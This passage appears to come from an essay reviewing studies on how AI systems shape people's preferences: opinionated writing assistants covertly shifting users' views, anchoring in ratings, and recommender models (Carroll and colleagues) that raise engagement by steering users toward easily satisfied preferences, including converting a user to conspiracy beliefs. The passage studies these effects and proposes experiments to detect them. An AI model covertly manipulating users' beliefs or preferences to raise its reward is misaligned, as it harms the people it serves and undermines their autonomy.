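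Anchoring also distorts the data the system learns from. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4 and her rating moves 30% of the way toward the prediction. She gives it 3.3, so the system's error appears to be 0.7 stars when it is really 1. If the system learns from her rating, it will keep overestimating how much she likes such films.

### Writing with a biased assistant

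In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, a language model the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. When a writer paused, gray text continued her sentence, and she could accept it word by word.

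In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way (d = 0.19). These effects are about as large as the effect of arguing for a policy in the 39-laboratory replication, where the freedom to refuse made no difference. The students in the replication knew they were arguing against their own view, whereas these writers were supposed to be giving their opinion. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

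Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so selection can't explain the differences between groups. But it can explain one finding they cite in support of self-perception, that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. People who already agreed with the assistant accepted more suggestions, so accepting one partly reveals an existing opinion, just as choosing a toaster partly reveals an existing preference.

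The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the writing, because they didn't want people to commit themselves to a position. Afterwards, they asked participants what they had thought before writing. The answers differed between groups by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made the earlier opinions about equal. Some people had apparently adjusted their memory to match their new opinion, like the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment.

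Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the suggestions fully explain the shift, partly because the assistant influenced the posts from the first sentence and its influence didn't grow. That pattern is weak evidence, because the posts contained text from the assistant and would have leaned toward its position from the start even if it had persuaded people gradually or not at all.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two further experiments in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favor of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the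 model's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

The list makes this a better experiment than the earlier one, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of writing from the effect of persuasion. A suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for something to say and continues her sentence, so she may pay it more attention than an argument she read several minutes earlier. Reading alone can also change opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* includes an experiment that measured support for an assault weapon ban before and after people read a single message.

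About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, and their attitudes also shifted toward the assistant's position. Selection probably doesn't explain this, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Selection alone should therefore make those who accepted none lean away from its position. They can't have inferred their opinions from text they accepted, because they accepted none. But they may have put an idea from a suggestion into their own words, in which case self-perception or dissonance could still explain the shift.

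The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw the model's suggestions moved toward its side, while opinions in the control group did not move. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, as Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports.

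Under most explanations, the warnings should have worked. People who know that a source is biased should find it less persuasive. They also have an outside explanation for what they wrote, which should weaken both dissonance and self-perception, as a $20 payment does. The warnings' failure fits better with what Williams-Ceci calls biased scanning, in which arguments for one side come to mind more easily. People can remember arguments whatever they think of the source. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and they measured only short-term effects.

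*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied how people write with such an assistant. The researchers interviewed 19 writers who had just used one, showing each a replay of their session, and analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had worked out what they thought. They spent much of their effort judging the assistant's ideas and elaborating on some of them, yet felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This link is partly circular because the suggestions continued what the writer had typed, so someone who was already going to write about bullying would have received more suggestions about bullying.

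Their account resembles self-persuasion, except that the assistant supplies the first reasons and the writer develops them. Researchers could also use replays like theirs to test whether writing adds to the effect of reading. They could show each replay to someone who writes nothing, then ask for that person's own opinion. If the viewers' opinions moved as far as the writers' had, writing would have added nothing. If the viewers were also asked to guess what the writer now thought, they would be in the position of Bem's observers.

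If people change their attitudes to justify what they wrote, or infer their attitudes from it, the effect should be stronger when they feel the text is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI suggestions than of emails they wrote without help. The difference was about 1 point on a seven-point scale for proposals and 0.85 for cover letters, though the type of document may explain part of it. Suggestions that imitated a person's own style raised the feeling of ownership by 0.43 points. On either theory, such suggestions should also change attitudes more, but the study did not test this.

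An assistant can also change a text without changing its writer's mind. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. A second language model classified the essays. The result doesn't show whether the writers themselves had become more neutral.

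### Living with an automated decision

In Laurin's experiments on speed limits and phone bans, people accepted restrictions that were certain and resisted ones that were uncertain. Many automated decisions are somewhere in between. A rejected applicant can appeal or change a few details and try again, and a company may restore a feature if enough users complain. If the results carry over to automated decisions, an appeal that seems worth making should keep people wanting what they were refused, while a final refusal should make them want it less.

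People may resist decisions made by software less than those made by other people. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people considered an unfavorable decision fairer, and accepted it more readily, when AI had made it. A fifth study, with 1,092 participants, tested whether learning about bias in AI would change this. But people can accept a decision without coming to prefer its outcome. An applicant may think a bank was fair to refuse her a loan and still want the loan as much as ever.

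Software can also remove an option without anyone noticing. If a music service stops recommending jazz and a listener doesn't notice, she can't resent or rationalize the loss. She may still listen to less jazz, and her listening history will look as though she has lost interest in it.

### What a choice log cannot show

A system that learns from choices usually has a log of what it offered and what each user picked. If users who pick a song tend to pick it again, they may have liked it all along, or picking it may have made them like it more. Collecting more of the same data may not help distinguish between these explanations.

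Consider two populations of users who repeatedly choose between songs A and B. In the first, tastes never change. Each user has a fixed probability of picking A, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, everyone starts out indifferent, and each pick makes the same pick more likely next time. After *n* choices, of which *k* were A, the probability of picking A is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

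In both populations, half the users pick A the first time. Two-thirds of those users pick it again the second time, and three-quarters of those who have picked it twice pick it a third time. Every possible sequence of choices is as common in one population as in the other. Mathematicians call the second process Pólya's urn. Since the logs have the same statistical pattern, no analysis of them can show whether choosing changed anyone's taste. Comparing the true order of the choices with the reverse order, as Zylberberg and colleagues did, would not help either.

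An experiment can separate the two populations. The system first offers a random half of users a choice between A and a song that nobody likes, and offers the other half a choice between B and the same song. It then offers everyone a choice between A and B. If tastes are fixed, half of each group will pick A. If the second process is at work, and picks like these count as much as any others, two-thirds of the first group will pick A and one-third of the second.

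Picking A over a terrible song is an easy choice, though, so a more realistic version would randomly vary which songs appear beside A, making some users more likely to pick it than others. The effect of picking A on later liking is then

difference in average liking for A / difference in the share who picked A.

If two groups see different lists of songs, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second pick song A, and the first group later rates A 0.2 points higher, the estimated effect of picking A is 0.5 points. This is the 0.2-point difference in ratings divided by the 0.4 difference in the shares picking A. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It is valid only if the lists affected later ratings solely by changing who picked A. If A also seemed better to the first group because it appeared beside worse songs, the estimate is too high.

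Chen and Risen's control is another solution. The company would randomly assign some users to rate the songs twice before choosing, and subtract their spread from that of users who choose after the first rating and before the second. The system must select both groups' options from the first ratings alone so that the comparison is fair. Users must also give their second rating before the song plays, or the result will include what they learned by listening to it. Detecting a d of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group, which is far easier for a music service to reach than for a psychology laboratory.

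### Models of influence on preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies predict how a new recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. They tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. At each step, a simulated user sees a list and tends to pick items that match her current preferences. Her preferences then shift toward ones she expects future lists to satisfy better, though she also gives weight to what she likes now. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and others.

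They compared a myopic recommender, which tries to maximize engagement with the next item, with one that tries to maximize engagement over many steps. They trained a third recommender for long-term engagement that also had to do well by two other standards: the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table gives the total engagement value of the items users picked, judged by each set of preferences.

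| Judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, with the added standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The last recommender got somewhat less engagement but did much better by the other two standards, as expected, since it was trained on them. The simulation shows that this kind of manipulation is possible, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable, so the recommender could increase engagement by moving people toward those preferences.

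Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer users' preferences from logs, and they assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. That assumption doesn't solve the problem of the two songs. A model trained on either population would learn to predict A with probability (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which could be the best estimate of a fixed taste or a description of a changing one. They hope real logs would come from many different recommenders. This would help if companies had assigned users to those recommenders at random, but not if users had ended up with them because of their tastes.

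In the simulation, preferences change because of what users expect to see rather than what they picked, so the closest experiments are those on constraint, such as the tuition study by Kay and colleagues. But real people sometimes want an option more when it is threatened. The simulated users can't respond this way, so the model may overstate how easily a recommender can lead people to want what it offers.

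*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of how an AI system decides what to do. In the standard model, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. When different cognitive states imply different best actions, someone has to decide which state's reward function to use.

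In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and it scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and from then on each further exposure scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps gives a total of

−100 + 100(*H* − 1),

which is positive once *H* is more than 2. A system that adds up satisfaction as Bob feels it at each moment will therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

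Judging everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one. If a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, the system will push him into it and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either makes the system too cautious or can reward unwanted influence. One of the overly cautious objectives allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

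The examples assume much larger effects than any experiment has found. Bob's values reverse after one action, while a biased writing assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But a system can still have an incentive to influence people when the effects are small. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two possible reward functions, that if influence raises the average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will use it. The proof assumes that the person never changes back. If a shift in taste wears off, the system has to keep giving up reward to renew it, and influence may no longer be worthwhile. How long such changes last therefore matters as much as how large they are, but there is little evidence on how long they last.

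Because θ includes beliefs, the model represents learning a fact and rationalizing a choice in the same way. That makes sense for predicting what a system will do, since either change can raise its reward, but it doesn't help to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

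### From one choice to thousands

None of these laboratory studies followed people through thousands of small choices arranged by one system that adapted to them, so any claim about the combined effect of such choices is extrapolation. Simply adding up the effects of single choices gives absurd results. If each pick of a thriller raised a viewer's liking for thrillers by 0.3 standard deviations and nothing wore off, 100 picks would raise it by 30 standard deviations. The effects must level off, fade or cancel out at some point, but studies of single choices between snacks can't show when that happens.

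An adaptive system might also have more influence per choice than an experimenter, because it can learn from each click which lists change a particular user's behavior and keep using those. But the user still hears about films from friends and finds out for herself that some of the recommended ones are bad.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people interacted repeatedly with an AI system, though it concerned judgments rather than preferences. On each of 300 trials, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They did so on about 33% of the trials in which the system disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those in which it agreed. According to the paper, interacting with the system made people's own judgments more biased.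 A similar experiment on preferences could have one group choose music for several weeks from lists that adapt to their picks, while a second group chooses from lists that adapt to a stranger's picks. Both groups would then choose from the whole catalog.
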